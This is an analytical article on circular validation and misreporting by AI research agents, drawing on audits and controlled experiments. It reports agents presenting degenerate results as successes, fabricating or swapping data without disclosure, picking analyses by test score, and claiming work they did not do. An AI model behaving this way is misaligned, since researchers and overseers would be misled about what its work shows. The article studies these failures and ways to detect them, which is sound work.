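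The comparison with the third version, which checked the record afterwards but did not require advance approval of the contract, is also doubtful. Chen gives this version a hallucination rate of 25% because two tasks failed the check. But Chen defines a hallucination as a task that the system marks as verified although its evidence is missing, and those two were not marked as verified, so by that definition this version's rate was also zero. The paper also gives this version's number of verified tasks as five in one table and six in another. Advance approval may still save computing time, since it can catch a faulty contract before the experiment runs.

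### A judge that relies on the agent's account

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran the experiments, and a separate agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluated the output. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted.

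The agents described degenerate outputs as successes, including a prediction error of exactly zero. Such an error almost always means something has gone wrong, for example that the program is comparing a value with itself. Trehan and Chopra traced these claims to evaluations that relied on the reports written during the experiment instead of the raw logs. Using a judge model from a different company gave little protection, because the judge worked from the first model's account of what had happened.

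The evaluating agent caught two broken experiments. In one, Claude Code compared a new planning method with a baseline on FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing ice without falling into a hole. Both methods had a catastrophe rate of 0.0, so the game was too easy to show whether the new one was safer. In the other, Claude Code had rebuilt an existing method as a baseline and accidentally given it zeros in place of rewards. The baseline performed 95% below published results, and the evaluating agent concluded that the experiment did not allow a valid test.

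Both experiments were uninformative, but neither was circular in itself. Circularity arises when a judge accepts the agent's summary of such an experiment as evidence that it worked. In the attempt that led to the accepted paper, a person had to point out the degenerate outputs. Trehan and Chopra's suggestion that judges read raw logs is sensible but untested, because they studied only four ideas and did not compare evaluation methods under controlled conditions.

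An agent that reviews its own work may praise a mistake. One agent in AutoResearchEval calculated that a study had 23% power, meaning a 23% chance of detecting a real effect, and in its review called the calculation "the most publishable insight in the paper". The agent had counted a factor of six twice, and the usual formula gives 8 to 14%.

More often, the agent found a serious fault and left it in place. Fei and colleagues recorded this failure in 660 of the 800 runs, more than any other. In one run, an agent calculated how strongly a reaction favours one of two mirror-image products. Its model gave an energy difference of about 2.0 kilocalories per mole, and its control gave exactly 0. According to the review, the control was bound to give 0 because the agent had used identical sets of molecular positions for both products, which made the comparison "partly circular". The review also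 recorded that one repetition had given the wrong sign. The agent still described the result as "robust" in its conclusion.

These reviews are more useful to a reader than they were to the agents. Fei and colleagues found only three borderline cases in which a review invented a fault, and say that every review that called a result circular or an artefact was right. An agent's criticism of its own result therefore deserves considerable weight, but its approval deserves very little. A system could also withhold a report until the agent has fixed the fault identified in the review or withdrawn the claim.

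### A hypothesis taken from the data

In neuroscience, "double dipping" means using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to measure the result. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, published by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues in 2009, made the term widely known. A brain scan consists of thousands of small volumes called voxels. Suppose a researcher selects the 100 voxels out of 10,000 that responded most strongly to faces, then uses the same scans to report how strongly they respond. Even if no voxel responds to faces, the selected 100 will average about 2.7 standard errors above zero, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed. In a second set of scans, their expected average is zero, because the errors that led to their selection will not recur.

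An agent in AutoResearchEval did the equivalent with a scoring service. It had built programs to detect attacks on computer networks and had to set thresholds for how suspicious a connection must look before a program raises an alarm. It submitted its predictions 128 times, read the accuracy on the hidden test data each time, and kept the thresholds that scored best, including 0.99992 for one dataset. The programs were legitimate, but the reported accuracy was measured on the same data the agent had used to choose the thresholds.

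The dependence is more complete when an agent fits its model to the known answer. Another agent set out to explain why four related compounds break down at different temperatures. It had found the published values, which range from about 330°C to 377°C, and it wrote a model with six adjustable parameters. An optimisation program then adjusted the parameters until the model matched the four temperatures to within about 0.1 degrees, and the agent reported that it had discovered the mechanism. Because the model had more parameters than there were measurements, the close match is weak evidence for any mechanism. The agent could have tested the model by predicting the temperature for a fifth compound before looking it up.

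The accepted paper in Trehan and Chopra's account is a less clear-cut case. The agents began with the idea that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, make the model answer inconsistently. A detector could then ask for several answers and measure how much their meanings differ. The detector failed on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful and harmless prompts. The revision agent changed the project into a study of why the detector fails, and another agent wrote new hypotheses.

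The first new hypothesis was that the detector does worse than simpler methods on JailbreakBench. This was a weak test because the agents had already seen the detector fail there. The second hypothesis concerned another benchmark, HarmBench, where the detector might have worked but also failed. The agents also predicted that in over 80% of the missed jailbreaks, the model would give nearly identical answers each time. The reported share ranged from 73% to 97%, so at least one result fell short of the prediction. Changing the hypothesis after a failure was reasonable here because the agents went on to make predictions that could fail.

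### How often the audit found it

Fei and colleagues sorted the faults in their 800 runs into 45 patterns. The table shows those most closely related to circular validation. Each of the eight agents attempted 100 tasks, so the numbers in the last column are also percentages.

| Pattern | Runs out of 800 | Lowest and highest count for one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circular validation or reliance on a shortcut | 552 (69.0%) | 64–74 |
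| Metric that does not reflect the research objective | 545 (68.1%) | 64–74 |
| Hypothesis that the experiment could not refute | 357 (44.6%) | 40–53 |
| Right result for the wrong reason | 350 (43.8%) | 26–53 |
| Design or analysis forced to fit a predefined outcome | 314 (39.2%) | 19–55 |

Only the first pattern is circular by definition, and even that one includes shortcuts. In one example, an agent had to learn from noisy observations how a simplified model of the atmosphere behaves. It recognised the model and typed in the standard equations, which gave an error of exactly 0.0, against 0.21 for the best published method. This is a shortcut in the terms used here, because the agent avoided the learning that the task was about. The share of circular runs within the 69% is unknown. Some circular runs may appear only in the other rows, and the counts cannot be added together because one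 run can appear in several rows.

The agents had instructions to avoid some of these faults. In the 70 of 100 tasks that were open-ended questions, they were instructed to state what result would prove their hypothesis wrong, and to consider the hypothesis not ready if no result could. These instructions evidently did not ensure that the hypotheses were falsifiable.

The stronger agents did not avoid circularity either. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest recorded faults overall, but also the most runs forced to fit a predefined outcome, 55 out of 100. GPT-5 mini had the fewest such runs, 19, but it also gave up early in 44 runs, so it had fewer finished analyses in which this could happen.

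These counts come from an AI judge that could read all the files from a run and re-execute code, and had to cite evidence for each fault. To check the judge, three human experts labelled 50 of the runs. After five rounds of refining the definitions, the experts agreed with one another at 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for individual patterns. The experts had also identified about 85% of the patterns the judge reported, and the judge found about 81% of the patterns the experts identified. If the same rates held for circular validation, the judge's false alarms and misses would roughly cancel, and the corrected share would be about 73%.

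That correction is only a rough guide, because Fei and colleagues do not report agreement separately for each pattern. They also appear to have refined the definitions on the same 50 runs they used to validate the judge. This is mildly circular, and agreement on the other 750 runs may be lower. The judge was a Claude model, as were two of the eight models it assessed. Without separate agreement figures for each model, readers cannot tell whether it judged those two more leniently.

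The judge's instructions may also have raised the counts. The judge was told to list 25 to 40 separate issues per run, and a checking program normally rejected an analysis with fewer than 28. After a rejection, the next attempt had to list at least five more. The judge could list fewer for a run with a single overwhelming fault, and had to describe strengths too, but a quota still encourages a judge to count doubtful cases. The experts used the same rubric, so comparing the judge with them might not reveal the effect.

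The run records show convincingly that agents validate claims circularly, because anyone can read the code and see where the agent wrote in the answer. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens outside these runs. Fei and colleagues excluded questions that required laboratory work or private data, limited each run to about four hours, and ran each agent once per task. Most of their tasks gave the agent no outside signal about whether its method was sound, which probably makes circular tests more common than in projects with a fixed dataset and an independent score. They also report no audit of human projects under the same rubric, so the 69% cannot show whether agents do this more often than people.

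## Controlled experiments on how agents choose and report their tests

Run records show that agents make these mistakes, but they rarely show why. An agent that tested its method on an easy dataset may have chosen it to get a high score, or it may have taken the first dataset it found. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change one thing, such as the scores the agent can see, and keep everything else the same. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah ran four experiments of this kind in their September 2025 study, the one that found the undisclosed synthetic data. The experiments covered the choice of easy datasets, leakage, the choice of a flattering metric, and the selection of results by their test scores.

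They tested two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. Agent Laboratory comes from the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University. The AI Scientist v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is an updated version of The AI Scientist.

### An invented task

Both systems worked on Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, a task the researchers made up. Each item is a row of symbols, and every symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule, such as that a row contains more circles than squares, divides the rows into two classes. The system has to build a program that learns from labelled examples which new rows satisfy the rule.

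A real task would have made the results hard to interpret. Language models are trained on text about the popular datasets, so a system might pick one because most papers use it, which is a defensible reason. It might also get a high score by reproducing someone else's solution from its training data. Luo and colleagues point out that metrics pose a similar problem, since there is usually some reason to prefer one standard metric to another on a real task. With an invented task, they could control the difficulty of each dataset, flip a known share of the labels, and define two metrics with equally good claims. However, a system might behave differently on a familiar task, where it has conventions to follow.

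### Which datasets the systems picked

In the first experiment, each system had to pick four datasets from a list of 20. The 20 datasets covered five levels of difficulty, which the list did not state. One version of the list gave a reference score for each dataset, presented as the best result so far, and a high score suggested that the dataset was easy. The other version left out these scores.

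Luo and colleagues ran Agent Laboratory 1,000 times with the scores shown and 1,000 times without them. They stopped each run once it had prepared its data, because a pilot study had shown that the choice of datasets did not change later. With the scores shown, 945 runs made an explicit choice, and 82.4% of those took the first four datasets on the list, whatever order the list was in. Without the scores, 79.6% of 927 runs did the same, so the system was evidently not looking for easy data. This habit is still bad, because whoever writes the list decides how hard the test will be, but shuffling the list would prevent any consistent advantage.

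The AI Scientist v2 wrote 1,000 research plans for each version, and the researchers did not run the planned experiments. Choosing datasets at random would give each difficulty level about 20% of the choices. Without the scores, 308 plans named their datasets, and the choices were slightly uneven across the levels (p = 0.31). With the scores, 350 plans named their datasets, and the choices shifted strongly towards easy ones.

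| Difficulty | Share of choices, scores hidden | Share of choices, scores shown | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18.0% | 47.1% | +29.1 |
| Moderate | 17.9% | 16.4% | −1.5 |
| Standard | 22.6% | 11.5% | −11.1 |
| Hard | 18.2% | 9.0% | −9.2 |
| Extreme | 23.3% | 15.9% | −7.4 |

The scores clearly caused the shift, but it is less clear why the system responded to them this way. It was told to explain how its chosen datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths", which could be read as permission to pick easy ones, and it could identify those from the scores. But it was also told to improve on the reference scores, which is hard to do on an easy dataset where the reference score is already near 100%. The system's choices would therefore produce papers with high accuracies, but not necessarily ones that beat the previous best. About two-thirds of the plans named no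 datasets, and the experiment does not show what those projects would have used.

### A ceiling on honest accuracy

To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues took a dataset in which half the rows satisfy the rule and randomly flipped a share of the labels in the test data. They did not tell the systems how many they had flipped. A program that has learned the rule perfectly will disagree with every flipped label, so its measured accuracy can be no higher than the share of labels left unflipped.

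Suppose a program applies the true rule correctly to a share a of the rows, and a share ε of the labels are flipped. Its expected accuracy is then

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

The first term covers rows where the program and the label are both right, and the second covers rows where both are wrong and therefore match. With 20% of the labels flipped, the formula becomes 0.2 + 0.6a. A program that guesses (a = 0.5) scores 50%, one that is right about 90% of the rows scores 74%, and a perfect one scores 80%. Only a program with information about the flipped labels has an expected score above 80%. On 10,000 test rows, the number used in two of the other experiments, a perfect program's score has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so chance would rarely take it above 81%.

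A score above the ceiling is strong evidence that something is wrong, but a score below it does not rule out leakage. If a program would score 60% without leakage but has memorised a quarter of the test rows, its accuracy will be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 100% = 70%, which is still well below the 80% ceiling.

Each system did 20 runs, half with 20% of the labels flipped and half with 30%. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, reporting 71% where the limit was 70%. Its code showed that it had used only part of the supplied data. With 1,000 rows, for example, one percentage point would be less than a standard error, so the excess means little. The fault was that the paper did not mention the smaller dataset. In another run, the system generated its own data, logged faster training or prototyping as the reason, and did not disclose this in the paper. That run reported 66%, which was below the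 ceiling, so the researchers found the problem only by reading the code.

The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the 80% ceiling in five runs, scoring 80.3% once, 97.48% once and 100% three times. The 80.3% score could easily be chance. The researchers found that in these five runs the system had used a sample of the supplied data or made up new data, and its papers sometimes did not say so. A perfect score is very unlikely on more than a handful of rows with flipped labels, so the highest scores probably came from data that the system had generated without label errors.

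Luo and colleagues found no run in which either system trained on the test data or otherwise leaked it, by their definition of leakage. In a later talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh says that the systems did peek at test data, which contradicts the paper she co-wrote. The distinction matters because locking away the test labels would stop peeking but would not stop a system from ignoring the test data and reporting a score on test data of its own. To prevent that, someone other than the agent has to run the final program on the original test data.

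### Two metrics that disagree

The third experiment used two metrics invented by Luo and colleagues to test whether a system reports whichever metric makes its result look better. Shape-weighted accuracy gives each row a weight equal to the number of different shapes in it, from 1 to 4, and divides the total weight of the correctly classified rows by the total weight of all rows. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. If a program misclassifies a row with four shapes and correctly classifies a row with one shape, its shape-weighted accuracy on those two rows is 1/5, or 20%. If each row has two colours, its colour-weighted accuracy is 50%.

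On clean data, a simple baseline program scored almost the same on the two metrics, 95.19% and 95.15%. The researchers then made the scores differ by flipping labels on some test rows. Flipping labels on rows that contained all four shapes reduced the baseline's shape-weighted accuracy to 68.0% and its colour-weighted accuracy to 71.5%. Flipping them on rows with all four colours instead reduced shape-weighted accuracy to 66.6% and colour-weighted accuracy to 61.6%. A system that chose the metric with the higher score would therefore report colour-weighted accuracy in the first case and shape-weighted accuracy in the second. The researchers also varied which metric the instructions listed first, and ran each system ten times on each of the four combinations of flipped labels and metric order.

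When shape-weighted accuracy came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported it alone in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less favourable metric. According to the logs, the system made this choice while planning, before it had any results. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, the system reported both metrics in 17 runs and shape-weighted accuracy alone in three. All three were among the ten runs in which shape-weighted accuracy was the more favourable metric. A system that looks for flattering results would be expected to show this pattern, but three runs are few enough that it could be chance. The order of the metrics in the instructions explains the system's choices much better than the scores do. If the researchers had flipped labels only on the colourful rows and always listed shape-weighted accuracy first, the system would have reported only the more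 favourable metric in all ten runs, and they might have wrongly concluded that it chose the metric for its score.

The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs. In two runs it reported only shape-weighted accuracy, although this was the less favourable metric. In the remaining 16 it reported neither, and used other measures such as training loss or a metric of its own.

Luo and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of intentional misuse by either system, which is reasonable for the runs that used the requested metrics. The 16 runs that replaced those metrics are harder to judge, because the experiment was not designed to show whether the new metrics made the results look better. Whatever the reason for the switch, readers of those papers would have trouble comparing the results with anyone else's.

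### Swapping the test scores

The fourth experiment produced the strongest evidence against the systems. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both generate several candidate experiments and use a reward function to decide which one to develop or report. Agent Laboratory's function scores each candidate from 0 to 1, while The AI Scientist v2's compares all the candidates and picks one. Both functions had access to the candidates' results on the test data, which a careful researcher would save for the final measurement.

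From each of 20 projects per system, Luo and colleagues took five candidates that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so the best candidate got the worst candidate's score and vice versa, and left the training and validation scores unchanged. The reward function chose ten times from each original set and ten times from each altered set. If it had ignored the test scores, the reversal would not have affected its choices. The table gives the share of 200 choices that went to each candidate.

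| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the lowest-ranked candidate about half the time when that candidate had the best test score, and never otherwise. Agent Laboratory also chose the lowest-ranked candidate more often when it had the best test score, but still preferred the candidate with the best validation score.

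Part of the shift is innocent, because a careful researcher might also hesitate to report a program that does well on validation data but badly on test data, as it may have overfitted. But the risk of overfitting does not justify choosing a program with the worst training and validation scores and the best test score. That pattern is odd enough that a researcher should suspect a mistake.

The AI Scientist chose the lowest-ranked candidate in 98 of 200 choices. The 200 choices came from only 20 projects, ten from each, so they are less informative than 200 independent choices would be. Still, the 98 choices must have come from at least ten different projects.

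The experiment does not show how much this selection inflated the results in finished papers. The inflation depends on the number of candidates, as in the formula for repeated analyses, and also on how noisy their scores are. If five candidates all have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.16 standard errors too high, which is about 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 test rows and 2.1 points on 500. With a large test set and few candidates, the bias would be small. A developer could also easily remove it by hiding the test scores from the reward function.

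### Finding the faults with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written rules on what to look for. It judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, run logs and code.

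| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults detected, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Flattering metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor flagged 47.0% of the faulty projects and 44.3% of the sound ones when it saw only the paper. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.06, so a warning was almost no evidence of a fault. When the auditor also had the logs and code, the ratio rose to 2.6. If one project in five has a particular fault, a warning from this auditor raises the probability of that fault from 20% to about 40%, and a clean verdict lowers it to about 7%. The auditor's verdicts are therefore useful for deciding which projects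 a person should inspect, but too unreliable to establish whether a project is faulty.

The paper alone reveals little about these faults because they mostly lie in what an author leaves out. A sentence giving the accuracy of one program on one dataset reads the same whether the agent tried one program or twenty. Leakage may come from a single line of code that puts test rows into the training data, and the paper may still correctly describe the split the agent intended. An auditor can find omitted runs by comparing the reported result with all the results in the log, and can find a bad split by reading the code. The paper partly reveals a choice of easy datasets to an auditor who knows which others were available. The auditor caught 67% of these cases from the paper, but also wrongly flagged 52% of the sound projects.

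The comparison may exaggerate the difference for some faults. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' real output, so the researchers planted them in existing projects. They describe planting leakage by changing the code and then editing the logs to match, but do not mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, an auditor who had only the paper could not tell the versions with and without leakage apart, so the auditor's accuracy was bound to be near 50%. Real leakage often leaves a trace in the paper, such as an implausibly high score. This objection applies less to the result for selection by test score, because the researchers name only leakage and metric misuse as examples of faults they had to plant.

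Undark reports that Shah has proposed that journals and conferences audit the logs and code of AI-generated research. The detection experiment supports this proposal if the logs are complete, because the same auditor would find nothing wrong with a system that deleted its failed runs or never recorded them.

### How the developers responded

The study attracted wider attention in May 2026, when Shah presented it at a research integrity conference in Vancouver. Library Learning Space (2026) quotes the opening of *Science*'s report, which says that both systems made up data and engaged in "p-hacking", a common name for selection. The synthetic datasets support the first charge, though the logs suggest that the systems made up data at least sometimes for speed. The p-hacking charge claims somewhat more than the swapped-score experiment showed, which was how the systems choose between candidates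 when someone alters the scores.

Two of the systems' developers accepted the criticism. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously" and said such systems already come with warnings that people must oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, who co-developed The AI Scientist v2, said he and his colleagues do not advocate publishing the systems' output as it is. Sakana AI did not respond to Undark's request for comment.

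Human oversight is a reasonable condition, but its value depends on what the person looks at. A user who reads only the finished paper has the same information as the auditor that scored 51%. Schmidgall conceded that researchers under pressure to publish may not check every step.

Schmidgall has since helped lead a much larger study, in which 936 agents wrote 936 studies over 12 weeks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that reviewers that ran the code and data caught flaws that AI reviewers working from the text missed. This result, from projects the agents produced themselves,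 agrees with the detection experiment.

### Evidence from newer systems

The four experiments covered two systems, one artificial task and one field, machine learning. The systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Luo and colleagues had to replace The AI Scientist v2's usual programming model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was being retired, with OpenAI's o3-mini. Far stronger models are now available, but as of late November 2026 no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiments with them. The 49% in the swapped-score table is therefore weak evidence of how often a current agent would make the same choice.

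The closest successor to the swapped-score experiment is a method from Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich's *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026). After an agent chooses an analysis, they reset the agent and rerun it on many smaller samples of the same data. They check whether it picks the same analysis more often in samples where that analysis happens to give a favourable result. An agent that chooses for other reasons should pick it about equally often whether or not the result is favourable.

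The difference also provides a correction. Let u be the p-value that the agent reported, a₁ the share of favourable samples in which it picks the same analysis again, and a₀ the share of the other samples in which it does so. A sample counts as favourable if the analysis gives a p-value no larger than u. The corrected p-value is

u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03 and picks the same analysis in 80% of the favourable samples but 40% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.388), or about 0.058, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the two percentages are equal, the p-value stays at 0.03.

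Gunsilius and colleagues found that newer agents differ in how much the results affect which analysis they report. They gave two agents the data from a famous study of minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it didn't choose an analysis for its result is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

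The method needs the agent to return to the same analysis reasonably often, so it works poorly with open-ended requests such as "find me something interesting". It also assumes that the agent's choices on the smaller samples predict its choices on the full data well.

Agents also still misreport their work. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine recent agents write 15 papers each, following up on published or forthcoming research, and compared every paper with its code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, even though the agents had received the rules in advance. The most common reasons were claims of work that the agent had not done, mismatches between the paper and the code, and numbers that contradicted the records. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the papers by the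 other six agents passed.

Those figures suggest that the best recent model is more reliable, but the judge was also GPT-6 Astra, so it may have graded its own work leniently. The check was also strict. A paper failed if it failed any one item, so the 114 papers that failed are not necessarily all worthless. Unlike the four controlled experiments, this comparison cannot separate one cause from another.

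Kasirzadeh and Shah, working with Bálint Gyevnár, have tested newer models for a different weakness in how agents choose data. They planted manipulated datasets where agents could find them while searching for data to analyse. Qubit's *Magyar kutató figyelmeztet* (2026) reports that the agents, which used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, downloaded the manipulated data in 84% of 450 trials, reached false or misleading conclusions in 50% and noticed the manipulation in 6%. Here someone else had tampered with the data, but the agents' failure to question a convenient dataset resembles Agent Laboratory's habit of taking the first four on the list.

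Auditors have probably improved more clearly than the agents they audit. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), three auditing agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, examined run logs that contained known attempts to cheat an evaluation. All three detected the cheating every time, and people who read the 15 audit reports agreed with the findings. But the cheating was conspicuous, and the auditors had been told what kinds to look for. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a programming agent used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. A warning about this had disappeared from the final report, and all three auditors missed the deletion even though they had the agent's research records.

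## Running agents on data that contain no effect

A negative control tests the agent directly, without relying on the agent's records as an auditor must. The evaluator runs the agent on data known not to contain the effect and counts the false findings.

### Building a negative control

For the pump project, an evaluator could proceed like this:

1. Decide in advance what will count as a finding, for example a report claiming that a sound distinguishes failing pumps from healthy ones with a p-value below 0.05.
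2. Remove the effect by shuffling the labels "failing" and "healthy" among the recordings. The recordings and the number of failing pumps stay the same, but the labels no longer have anything to do with the sound.
3. Give the shuffled data to a fresh copy of the agent, with the same instructions, tools and time limit as in the real project.
4. Repeat with a new shuffle each time, and count the findings.

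The third step has to include everything the agent normally does, especially its choice of which analysis to report. Kamitani and Shirakawa call a control that leaves this out "shallow". If the agent reports the best of 20 detectors but the evaluator tests only that one on shuffled labels, the control will measure the 2% false-pass probability of a single analysis and miss the 33% probability that at least one of 20 independent analyses passes falsely.

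The shuffle should also come before the agent divides the data. Then, if the agent's code copies test recordings into the training data, the detector can memorise their shuffled labels and score well even though the labels are random, which exposes the leak.

The shuffled runs also provide a baseline for judging a single real result. If the agent's best detector is 71% accurate on the real data and none of 99 shuffled runs reaches 71%, the p-value is 1/100. This p-value needs no further correction for the agent's 20 attempts, because the agent was equally free to choose among its attempts in every shuffled run.

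### Eleven datasets with and without their signal

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, 2026) ran this kind of control on GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They used 11 datasets from earlier research, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent analysed the data and answered with a number from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). To remove the effect, the researchers shuffled every column independently. In a dataset about footballers, for example, each row then combined the skin tone, position and red cards of different players. They ran the agent 100 times on the real version of each dataset and 100 times on shuffled versions.

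The researchers also varied the runs in ways that should not affect a competent analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic ones, swapped the column names, or began the question by stating a strong belief that the answer was yes or no. The type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in scores on every dataset, so even telling the agent what to expect had little effect.

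Rewolinski and colleagues then applied two checks. The "Yes" check tests whether the agent's average score on the real data is above 50 by more than chance would explain. A program picks 100 scores at random from the agent's 100 scores on the real data, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times. The dataset passes if fewer than 5% of these averages are 50 or below.

The second check uses the overlap coefficient, which measures how similar the scores on real data are to the scores on noise:

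OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_shuffled are smoothed curves showing how often the agent gives each score x. An overlap of 0 means that the two sets of scores share no values, and an overlap of 1 means that they have the same distribution. Someone who sees one score and has to guess whether it came from real or shuffled data, with both equally likely, can be right at most 1 − OVL/2 of the time. The researchers set the limit for passing at an overlap of 0.2, where the guess can be right at most 90% of the time.

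| Question | Average score, shuffled data | Average score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a teacher's beauty affect student ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
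| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher get better results? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | "Yes" only |
| Do group size and location affect who wins contests between capuchin monkeys? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
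| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on other people's choices vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

An agent can fail both checks without making a mistake, because the right answer may be no. For example, other researchers have disputed the claim about hurricane names.

The school dataset, caschools, has an average score of 55.8 with a standard error of about 2. That is nearly three standard errors above 50, and the "Yes" check gives a p-value of 0.0016. But the individual scores had a standard deviation of 19.9, and many were as low as the scores the agent gave to noise. The overlap between the two sets of scores is 0.280, so someone judging from a single score whether the data were real would be right at most 86% of the time.

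Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that the agent's "yes" answer may not be grounded in the school data. This seems too harsh, because the average was 39 points higher on the real data than on the shuffled data, and the mortgage dataset passed both checks with a gap of only 24 points. The agent was probably responding to something real in the school data, but inconsistently. This may be because schools with small classes also differ in other ways, such as family wealth, so the answer depends on what each run adjusts for. The limit is also arbitrary, and the school dataset would have passed at 0.3.

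A user would normally run the agent once, and a single run could have produced a yes on any of the 11 datasets. For eight of them, five to ten runs were enough to reproduce the result of all 100 runs more than 95% of the time. The school dataset needed at least 50 runs to reproduce it even half the time, and the mortgage dataset needed about 100. The mortgage figure may be too low, because a sample of 100 runs was bound to match the result of all 100.

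### Why the agent found effects in noise

On shuffled data, the agent's average score was below 50 for every dataset, but in some runs it still gave a confident yes. Rewolinski and colleagues attribute most of these answers to two mistakes.

The first was misreading p-values. In one run on the shuffled data about affairs, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair. The agent's two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, neither of which is evidence of a difference. It still concluded that having children reduces affairs and gave a score of 80, although its instructions were to answer no when the evidence for a relationship was lacking.

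The second was selection. In a run on the shuffled data about children's choices, the agent tested the effects of age and of eight research sites on two outcomes. It found no effect of age on either outcome, and no difference between sites on the first. On the second outcome, the smallest p-value for a site was about 0.006, and the agent answered "a qualified yes" with a score of 70. Comparing seven sites with the eighth on two outcomes, and testing age on both, makes 16 tests. If the tests were independent, at least one p-value would be 0.006 or lower about 9% of the time.

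The agent could not reliably predict which of its conclusions were fragile. The researchers gave each finished analysis to another copy of the agent and asked it how many of 100 repeats would score higher if they made slightly different but reasonable choices. They then compared these estimates with the share of the other runs that scored higher. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect ordering, was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. The agent hedged, with most of its estimates between 30 and 70.

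Human analysts also disagree with one another. In an earlier project, 29 teams analysed the football data. For this study, three data scientists scored those teams' reports on the same scale. About 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agent's runs counted as a yes, and the human scores were more evenly spread. The comparison covers only one dataset, so it doesn't show that agents are generally more consistent than people.

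### Limiting false positives across a series of tests

POPPER, the system that runs a series of tests intended to refute a hypothesis, tries to prevent false findings instead of measuring them afterwards. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe how it works. One agent proposes a test of something that the hypothesis implies, having seen the names of the available tables and columns but not the data. A second model checks that the test is relevant. Another agent then runs the test and calculates a p-value, which POPPER converts into an e-value:

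e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

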